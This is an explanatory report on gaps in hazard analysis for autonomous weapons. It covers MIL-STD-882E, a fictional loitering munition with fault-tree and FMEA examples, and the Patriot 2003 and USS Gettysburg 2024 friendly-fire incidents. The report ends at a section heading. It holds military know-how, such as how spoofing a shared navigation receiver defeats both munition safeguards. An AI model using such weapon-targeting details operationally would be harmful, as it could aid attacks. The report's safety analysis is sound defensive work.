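# Gaps in hazard analysis for software-intensive autonomous weapons

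## How weapons are analysed for hazards, and what the methods assume

Engineers use hazard analysis to find, before anyone uses a system, the conditions under which it could kill or injure people it should not. They do this for aircraft, chemical plants, railway signals and weapons. For weapons, which are meant to cause harm, the analyst looks for harm that nobody intended, such as a warhead exploding in its launch tube, a missile hitting a friendly aircraft or a drone diving into a bus.

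The US military has had a standard for analysing weapons for hazards since 1969. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a lightly amended version of the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Its methods were developed for hardware that breaks and software that follows written rules. Some weapons now choose their own targets, and a few of them do so using machine learning rather than rules written by programmers.

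### The terms, and an example weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes weapons that operators can monitor and override, as long as the weapons need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks.

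The line between the two depends on both what the weapon can do and how a military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can run a whole attack by itself. An operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the maker's chief executive. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably met the US definition decades before the current debate. Other governments and campaigners use other definitions. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, wrote in October 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that there is no consensus on the term. The American wording may change too. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered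 an update of the directive, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid revision.

The example from here on is a fictional loitering munition, a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead in its nose. A soldier draws a box on a map to mark the mission area, then launches the munition from a tube. It flies to the area and circles for up to half an hour while software checks each camera image of the ground for armoured vehicles. When the software finds one, the munition arms its warhead and dives. Nobody approves the dive, so the munition is autonomous under the directive. Real weapons come close to this description. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed the V2U loitering munition in February 2025. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

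Hazard analysis uses three more terms. A hazard is a real or potential condition of a system that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A causal factor is a failure, error, interaction or outside influence that brings the hazard about. For the example munition, one hazard is that it can begin an armed dive outside its mission area. A welded electrical contact in the arming switch could be a causal factor. The mishap would be the dive killing a farmer. The hazard may exist in every munition of the type for years before any mishap occurs, so analysts look for hazards rather than wait to count accidents.

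Directive 3000.09 adds the term "unintended engagement" for the most important mishap in an autonomous weapon. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. For years, MIL-STD-882E contained little on the subject. Its 2012 foreword referred to protecting personnel, defense systems, property and the environment. The risk of civilian harm was not added and defined until the amendment of 27 September 2023, as Hales (2023) described in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

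### Written rules and trained networks

The software that looks for vehicles could work in either of two ways, and the choice matters a great deal for the analyst.

In rule-based software, programmers write down the conditions and the responses. A rule in an air defence system might label an object a missile if it is descending steeply, is moving faster than a set speed, and does not answer a friendly identification signal. An engineer can read the rule, trace each branch, and test it just above and just below the set speed. If the rule is wrong, the engineer can identify the line at fault.

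A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights. To build the munition's vehicle finder, engineers collect images that people have labelled "armoured vehicle" or "something else". They run an image through the network, compare the output with the label, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. The finished network may be very good at its task, but it contains no explicit rule about turrets or tracks. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know what the network will do with a tractor under a tarpaulin. The only way to find out is to test it on one, and there may be many other unusual objects that nobody thought to test.

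Most AI in weapons was still rule-based in early 2026. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that the "vast majority" of these systems are rule-based, but she also describes significant efforts to bring in neural networks. Horowitz and Kahn give a slightly different picture in their Council on Foreign Relations article, where they write that autonomy in weapons often relies on older AI or on computer vision models, and that it is not yet clear what large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would add. Neither account includes a count of systems, and militaries publish little that would allow one. Computer vision is the part of the new technology that has reached the battlefield, and the example munition uses it.

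### The process in MIL-STD-882E

The standard has eight elements, starting with a plan for the safety work and ending with upkeep over the system's life. The six in between form a fairly simple sequence.

Engineers first identify hazards by examining the hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), intended use and operating environment, as well as accident records from older systems. They record each hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can open.

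They then rate each hazard for probability and assign it to one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers any death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and losses. Because one death is enough for the highest category, a dive that kills a single farmer gets the same severity rating as one that kills forty people on a bus.

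Probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, with a further level, Eliminated, for hazards that the designers have removed. Training or warnings are not enough for a hazard to be rated Eliminated. The Department of Defense prefers measured rates where they exist and otherwise allows verbal descriptions. The table below gives example probability figures from an optional appendix, along with the risk level for each combination of severity and probability.

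| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (from 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (from 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (from 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
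| Improbable (under 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme has to choose whether to express a probability per mission, per flight hour, per firing, per year of service, or over the life of one item. For a munition that flies once, a mission and a lifetime are the same. The department concedes that a failure probability for software cannot be estimated from past data, so it ranks each software function by how much control it has over the hardware and sets the depth of analysis and testing to match.

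The next step is to reduce the risk, using measures in a fixed order of preference. The first choice is a design without the hazard. If an operator picked every target for the example munition, the software could not pick the wrong one, though the operator still might. The second is to change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for instance with a smaller warhead. The third is to add engineered features that interrupt the sequence, such as a switch that keeps the warhead safe until the munition reaches its box. Warning devices come fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. According to Hales, the Pentagon plan behind the 2023 amendment named three features of the higher-ranked kinds for future weapons: rendering a weapon safe, aborting an attack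 after launch, and scaling the yield.

Engineers then verify that each measure is in place and works, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection. An official with the authority to accept the remaining risk must do so before anyone is exposed to the hazard. If the risk is High or Serious, a representative of the units that will use the weapon must formally agree first. This process covers only known hazards, so a hazard that nobody identified at the start is still present when the weapon is fielded, without having been recorded, rated or accepted.

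### What the four main analyses add

The process includes little guidance on how to find hazards, which is covered by a set of optional analysis tasks. If a contract calls for the standard but names no task, the contractor must follow only the definitions and general requirements. Four of the tasks make up most of the hazard analysis for a weapon.

Engineers do the preliminary hazard analysis early, when the design may be little more than a concept. They work through a checklist that includes energy sources, explosives, inadvertent activation, operating environment, human error and software commands that are late, wrong or missing. They give each hazard a first rating based on the best data they have, often from older weapons. For the example munition, engineers would first record "armed dive outside the mission area" and "dive on a vehicle that is not military" at this stage.

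In the functional hazard analysis, engineers work from a list of the system's functions (navigate, search, classify, arm, dive) instead of its parts. For each function, they ask what would happen if it were lost, degraded, incorrect, mistimed or out of sequence. An arming function that works perfectly but two minutes early is a hazard that might not appear in a list of broken parts. The engineers also identify the functions whose failure would lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and assign each to hardware, software or a person. They trace software functions to the smallest unit of the design, such as a module. This is routine for rule-based code, but in the example munition the only unit that "classify" can be traced to is the whole network.

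A subsystem hazard analysis covers the components within a single piece of equipment, so the navigation unit, the camera and the fuze would each get their own. Engineers look at how components fail, at single faults that can defeat the subsystem, and at common-mode failures, in which several components fail in the same way. They also check that the subsystem meets its safety requirements and that the safety measures have not created new hazards.

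The system hazard analysis covers interfaces between subsystems, events that coincide or depend on one another, common causes, and the effects of human error on the whole system. For example, the camera might stamp each image with a time while the navigation unit runs a second behind. Each meets its own specification, but the munition still dives at the place where the vehicle was a second ago. Both this analysis and the subsystem hazard analysis treat a person as a component with inputs and outputs like any other.

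### A fault tree and a row of FMEA

The standard leaves the choice of technique to the contract and to the government's programme manager. Two of the oldest techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), illustrate the reasoning best.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. For the example munition, the event is an armed dive outside the mission area, or an unwanted release. Two safeguards protect against it: an arming switch keeps the warhead unarmed outside the mission area, and a check in the flight computer refuses any dive that would end there. The example assumes the worst case for everything else, in which the camera detects something vehicle-like outside the area on every mission and only the safeguards prevent a release. Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 missions.

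```
Unwanted release outside the mission area     1 in 1,000,000
  |
  AND (both must happen)
  |-- Arming switch closes too early          1 in 1,000
  |-- Flight computer fails to block dive     1 in 1,000
```

An AND gate means that the event above it occurs only if everything below it occurs. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(release) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

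An analyst can extend the tree downwards through OR gates, where any one cause is enough to produce the event above. If the switch can close early because its contacts weld (6 missions in 10,000) or because a wire shorts (4 in 10,000), it will close early in about 1 mission in 1,000, since both faults will rarely occur in the same mission. The analyst can keep adding causes until every branch ends in a part with a known failure rate.

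On the example scale, an unwanted release with a probability of exactly one in a million per flight is Remote, because Improbable covers only lower probabilities. The release can kill, so its severity is Catastrophic, and the risk is Serious according to the table. If the probability were slightly lower, the risk would be Medium, and the users' representative would no longer have to formally agree to it. If the army buys 10,000 of these munitions and flies each once, it should expect 0.01 unwanted releases in total.

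FMEA runs the other way. The analyst takes one component at a time, lists how it can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the system. A single row for the arming switch might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Immediate effect | Effect on the weapon | Worst severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arming switch | Closes too early | Contacts weld under vibration | Warhead arms outside the mission area | One of two safeguards lost; release follows if the flight computer also fails to block a dive | Catastrophic | Second switch in series; contact test before launch |

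A full FMEA for even a small munition runs to hundreds of rows. It covers individual parts thoroughly and is good at identifying single failures that nothing else would stop. Because it is weak at identifying combinations of failures, engineers use it together with fault trees.

### Six assumptions

Both techniques, and much of the process around them, rest on six assumptions: mishaps come from failures, failures are independent, software is deterministic, the configuration is fixed, the environment is known, and no one is attacking the system. The standard does not list these assumptions, and parts of it conflict with some of them. They are reasonable for a switch or a fuze. The following sections use cases to test whether they hold for weapons and vehicles that depend on software, networks and machine perception.

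Fault trees and FMEA assume that mishaps come from failures. Every box in the fault tree is something going wrong with a part, and every row of the FMEA starts from a failure mode. Suppose the munition is circling inside its permitted area and its camera records a school bus with a flat roof and a luggage rack. The camera works, and the network performs its arithmetic without error but returns a high score for "armoured vehicle". The arming switch closes at the right moment, since the munition is where it should be. Neither safeguard has failed, so the fault tree has no branch for the mishap that follows. An analyst could add an FMEA row, "network mislabels bus", but would have no cause or rate to enter. Directive 3000.09 defines "failure" much more broadly, to include any inability to perform as intended and even unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Mislabelling the bus is a failure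 under that definition, but the definition does not give an engineer a way to find it in advance. STPA, a later method, starts from unsafe commands instead of broken parts.

The multiplication in the fault tree is valid only if failures are independent. In general the probability that both safeguards fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. The arming switch and the flight computer in the example both need to know where the munition is, and suppose both get the answer from one satellite navigation receiver. If the receiver places the munition inside the box when it is outside, both safeguards give way together. Let that happen once in 10,000 missions, on top of the separate failures already counted:

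P(release) ≈ 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 101/1,000,000

The risk is about a hundred times what the first tree gave, and the expected number of unwanted releases from 10,000 munitions rises from 0.01 to about one. The hazard is still rated Serious, because the risk matrix's Remote band spans three orders of magnitude and covers both values. The Department of Defense tells analysts to look for common causes, and a careful analyst would catch a shared receiver. Shared weaknesses in two neural networks are harder to spot. If a designer adds a second network as a cross-check and trains it on the same images, both may misidentify the same bus.

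Cummings calls a system deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Written rules usually qualify, and an engineer who has tested a simple rule on both sides of its threshold has good reason to trust it on other inputs. A neural network can also qualify, because once its weights are fixed after training, it can give the same image file the same score every time. But a camera in flight never captures the same image twice, and a small change in light or angle can change the label. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence of how a network will behave on other inputs than it is for a simple rule. Generative models usually add randomness, and Cummings places generative AI in weapons at the extreme of both non-determinism and danger to people.

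A hazard analysis also describes one version of a weapon. The standard defines the risk of a test or a fielding in terms of "a specified hardware/software configuration", and the government keeps a record of the configuration that the official accepted. If engineers replace the arming switch, they can redo the affected rows of the analysis and leave the rest. But retraining the network may change every weight in it, and so change its output for images that nobody meant to affect. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 nonetheless calls for tests that autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", partly so that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. It also requires new testing after changes and, for weapons subject to senior review, another review if the algorithms differ substantially from those approved. More frequent updates therefore require more of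 this work, or leave the crew relying on an older analysis.

The standard defines a system as performing its function "within a stated environment". For a switch, that can be a short list of ranges for temperature, vibration, humidity and salt, all of which laboratories can reproduce. The environment of a vehicle finder is everything that might pass under the camera in any weather, which nobody can list in full. It includes snow, even if the training images came from a summer exercise, and makes of farm machinery that those images didn't include. The directive partly addresses this by requiring monitoring for changes in operating environment, data inputs and use once a weapon is in service, though such monitoring finds some hazards after the weapon has encountered them.

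The sixth assumption, that no one is attacking, is especially odd for a weapon. The failure rates in a fault tree describe failures caused by wear, vibration and chance. An opponent who can feed a false position to the munition's receiver will do so whenever it is useful, not at random once in 10,000 missions, and the shared-receiver branch of the tree then has a probability close to one. The 2012 text's checklist of 20 considerations for preliminary hazard analysis does not include deliberate interference. Directive 3000.09 covers it much more fully. Its definition of failure includes cyber-attack, jamming, spoofing and decoys, and it requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. But in its instructions to the armed services, the Department of Defense assigns software system safety to MIL-STD-882E and cybersecurity to a separate instruction, DoDI 8500.01, so the engineers who calculate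 the odds of an unwanted release and the engineers who try to break into the munition can each finish without seeing the other's work.

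## Friendly fire by Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Militaries investigate the loss of their own aircrew closely and sometimes publish the findings, so friendly fire offers some of the best public evidence on how a weapon system comes to attack the wrong target. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet, and Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 during the same campaign. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed another. The Tornado and Gettysburg cases are evidence about networks and automation, not full autonomy, because the Patriot battery's crew launched the missile at the Tornado and people authorised both of the Gettysburg's shots.

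Newer losses cannot yet serve as evidence. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, mentioned three F-15s that friendly fire brought down early in the war with Iran. Accounts that blame Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of these F-15Es in March 2026 still need checking against an investigation. On 4 December 2026 an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and two days later US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, called that statement the first public explanation. It is preliminary, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

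### The Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003

Patriot combines a radar, a control computer and missile launchers. In the Iraq war, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The second had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which presents the British board of inquiry's findings, traces the symbol to the criteria in Patriot's computer. The software compared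 each track's flight profile and other characteristics with a stored description of anti-radiation missiles. Because that description had to cover the many types in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, it was so broad that a jet descending towards its base matched it.

The crew then checked for a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. A correct reply identifies a friend, but no reply is ambiguous, since it could mean an enemy missile or a friendly jet with a failed transponder. Patriot's criteria treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

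The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, worked throughout, but the Tornado did not respond to it. Ground crew had tested the jet's Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and the board learned that some such failures might not be indicated in the cockpit. The coalition also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a power failure that disabled the entire transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

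The battery also had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called operating without a direct link "autonomous", which is a different sense of the word from the one in Directive 3000.09. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

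The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired one missile, which killed both men aboard. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

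Much less is public about the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the American who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret. Its public summary does not reconstruct the engagement and acknowledges that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

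The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board sorted the problems across the Patriot incidents into three groups. First, Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Second, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not share a reliable common picture. Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

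### The night of 21 December 2024

USS Gettysburg is a cruiser built around the Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to displays and missile launchers. It had recently become the first ship to complete a long and controversial modernisation programme, according to the American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). In the Red Sea, it commanded air and missile defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthis in Yemen. The Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation of the incident on 4 December 2025. The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" in the group. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking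 up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

The ship had three main electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. Mode 5 is the newer, encrypted form of IFF. Link 16 is a data network on which each participant broadcasts its own position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), drawing on the redacted investigation, reports that all three had known problems when the ship deployed.

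In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 malfunctions a day. Five more IFF failures occurred in the last five hours, about twice that rate if the log counted them the same way. The crew reset the equipment each time and did not tell the strike group, whose commander had ordered every American unit to have fully working IFF. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described intermittent faults in which old IFF data stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and IFF data did not match the tracks from CEC. Link 16 was out from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

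The cruiser's crew and the air wing had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier. Air wing staff could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defence team attending the rehearsal for that day's strike on Yemen. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other.

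The Houthis answered the strike sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called up the chain of command. By late evening most aircraft had landed on the carrier, but two fighter patrols, some jets serving as refuelling tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye, the group's airborne radar aircraft, were still flying. Observers on the cruiser believed that every aircraft had landed. The Hawkeye's radar was having problems, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before the engagements. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had also taken over in the ship's combat information centre and did not know about the IFF fault.

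At 23:23 Zulu the ship detected two tracks, both F/A-18F Super Hornets coming in to land. The first was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and the second was about five nautical miles behind. The crew had tagged both as unknown and came to treat them as anti-ship cruise missiles. The captain chose to fire in self-defence, the crew announced the engagement by radio, and the ship launched an SM-2 interceptor at about 23:24. It launched a second missile after a similar cycle of roughly 40 seconds.

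The first jet's crew assumed that the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected. The second jet's pilot accelerated and manoeuvred, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

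The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

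### What a part-by-part analysis would have found

FMEA is designed to identify some of these causes. An analyst applying it to the Tornado's transponder would list failure of the power supply, with "no reply to interrogation" as the effect. On many FMEA forms, the analyst must also record how the failure would be detected, which would reveal the missing cockpit warning. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a warning for every failure mode and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off, both ordinary measures for an unreliable component.

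Existing hazard analysis methods could also have dealt with the Gettysburg's IFF failures. A fault tree might initially treat "IFF fails to identify friendly aircraft" as a rare event, but the ship's own log showed that it had become routine. Someone needed to update the analysis with the logged failures and ask whether the ship should still be the strike group's air defence commander. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted personal responsibility for not assessing the total risk that had built up in the group.

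Patriot's computer measured the Tornado's flight correctly and matched it to its stored classification criteria, as its designers intended. FMEA starts from the failure of a part, and no part had failed. To find this hazard, an analyst would have had to compare the criteria with the flight paths of friendly aircraft landing near the battery. Similarly, the Gettysburg's procedure of reducing radar coverage to protect the helicopter worked as intended, but it left the ship with less coverage shortly before the crew had to identify two jets.

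| Causal factor | State of the equipment | Would a part-by-part analysis find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado's transponder silent, with no cockpit warning | Broken | Yes |
| No Mode 1 codes in the Patriot battery | Intact but missing data | Probably, as a lost function |
| Patriot's criteria match a descending jet | Worked as specified | No |
| Return route planned without regard to Patriot positions | No equipment fault | No |
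| Gettysburg's IFF fails many times a day | Broken intermittently | Yes |
| IFF data do not match CEC tracks | Fault in the connection | Only if the analysis covers both systems |
| Ship's radar coverage reduced for a helicopter | Worked as specified | No |
| Hawkeye's radar unreliable | Impaired | Yes, but in the aircraft's own analysis |
| New watch unaware of the IFF fault | No new equipment fault | No |

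A thorough system hazard analysis could find more than the last column suggests. But it covers only what the contract defines as the system, and several of these causes are outside that definition.

### Hazards that no single programme owned

Before the war, two careful engineers might have analyzed the Tornado hazard separately, one for the aircraft and one for Patriot. The aircraft engineer would list "transponder fails" and correctly note that procedures exist for returning without IFF. The Patriot engineer would list "friendly aircraft resembles a missile" and note, also correctly, that a friendly aircraft will answer the interrogator. Each analysis relies on the other system as its safeguard. But the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had failed, so the procedures could not help them, and Patriot's interrogator could not identify an aircraft that was unable to answer.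 Both engineers could close the item in their own hazard records while the combined hazard remained unresolved.

Responsibility for the airspace was divided. The US-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated flights and had tactical control of air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures, which were written without taking account of where the batteries were and which way their missiles could fly.

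On the Gettysburg, some of the boundaries were within the ship's own software. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the program that combined identification data: Mode 5 replies, the positions that aircraft report over Link 16, and reports from the electronic warfare operators. One operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, Eyer wrote, but the report never got through. The Navy's engineering command had delivered the program with these faults and had not told the ship. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out, so these details are less reliable than the Navy's findings.

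If Eyer is right, the three kinds of identification data shared a weak point, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the risk. The example munition's two safeguards similarly shared a satellite receiver.

The Navy has confirmed part of this. An officer told reporters, as quoted by TWZ, that the problem connecting IFF to other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. However, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that testing of an Aegis version it assessed in March 2025 continued to raise concerns about software stability and hardware reliability in the displays and radar.

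According to Shukla, control was also split between two ships, with an officer on the Truman controlling the defending fighters and the Gettysburg controlling missile defence. Both worked under "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior objects. That arrangement depends on the superior seeing what is happening in time to object. Shukla argues that known faults in IFF and data links should have led commanders to impose tighter control. Even a complete hazard analysis of Aegis would not have covered who commanded the fighters that evening.

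### Why the crews trusted the display

Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board found that their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. This made sense for a mass missile attack, in which hesitation could result in the loss of the battery's radar and the deaths of its crew. In the 2003 war, however, the Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement.

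Those proportions change the meaning of an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

False alarms = 41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1

True alarms = 9

Share of alarms that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

In a drill with one friendly aircraft for each missile, about one in 10,000 alarms from the same software would be false. A crew trained on such drills would reasonably learn to trust the symbol on the screen. The counts from the war were two friendly aircraft engaged and nine ballistic missiles, so the illustration is not far-fetched.

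A mishap's probability rating under MIL-STD-882E also depends on whether the probability is measured per observation or over the whole war. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a wrong engagement, three million observations would produce about three wrong engagements. The risk per observation would be at the bottom of the standard's Remote band, even though at least one wrong engagement would be likely during the war.

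The alarm on the Gettysburg was more plausible because the group really was under attack. A US official said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The watch wrongly trusted the absence of a friendly identification because they believed that IFF and Link 16 were working. If those systems had been working, two jets without a friendly identification would have been good grounds for suspicion. Breaking Defense reported that investigators faulted crew up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

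In both cases, a person made the decision to fire but relied mainly on the software for information. Hazard analysts often count a human decision as an extra safeguard, but it adds little protection unless the person has another way to check, such as a voice link to the pilot or an accurate list of who is still flying. STPA, the subject of the next section, covers launch orders based on incorrect information.

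### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow was pessimistic about how much better analysis could prevent such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after he studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

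In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, assumed that an autonomous weapon would work properly under most conditions and asked what would happen when it did not. As a weapon becomes more complex, the possible interactions within it and with its surroundings become too numerous to test. Better design, testing and training reduce the risk, but failures are inevitable over a long enough time. Scharre measured a weapon's damage potential by the harm it could do before an operator could correct it. With nobody approving each attack, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time.

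The reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied groups that ran dangerous, complex and fast-moving operations with very few accidents. One of their main examples was the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier. They attributed the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks by different people, close attention to small faults and a culture in which even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. In their view, complexity makes accidents possible, but the organisation largely determines whether they happen. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of US nuclear weapons, and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow.

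The Tornado case supports Perrow's argument about speed. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide, and the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited. The case gives less support to the idea of an accident that no one could foresee. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", since many exercises had already shown it, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The broad criteria, missing codes and silent transponder could each have been discovered beforehand, but nobody seems to have worked out what they would do together.

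The Gettysburg case fits the high-reliability account better, but as an example where the conditions for reliability were absent. The crew did not report repeated small faults, the ship had hardly trained with the group, and warnings were too weak or too late. Eyer wrote that at least one person on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. The carrier's escort also shot at an aircraft on final approach to the carrier, the setting that inspired the theory.

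Neither theory is easy to disprove. Supporters of normal accident theory can attribute a long safe period to luck, and supporters of high-reliability theory can say after any accident that the organisation was not reliable enough. Investigators who call an accident preventable also have the benefit of hindsight. The two cases support a more modest claim than Scharre's: most of the contributing factors were known or knowable, but their combinations went unexamined because they crossed programmes, services and commands. Wider analysis would have caught some of these combinations. Scharre's argument about exposure still holds, because a rare combination becomes likely once a military runs the same risk millions of times.

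His argument about damage still holds, even though human approval failed as a safeguard in both cases. The Gettysburg took about 40 seconds over each engagement, and almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. A weapon working at that pace without human approval could have begun seven or eight engagements in that time if enough aircraft had been in range.

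## The US missile defence assessment and the STPA method

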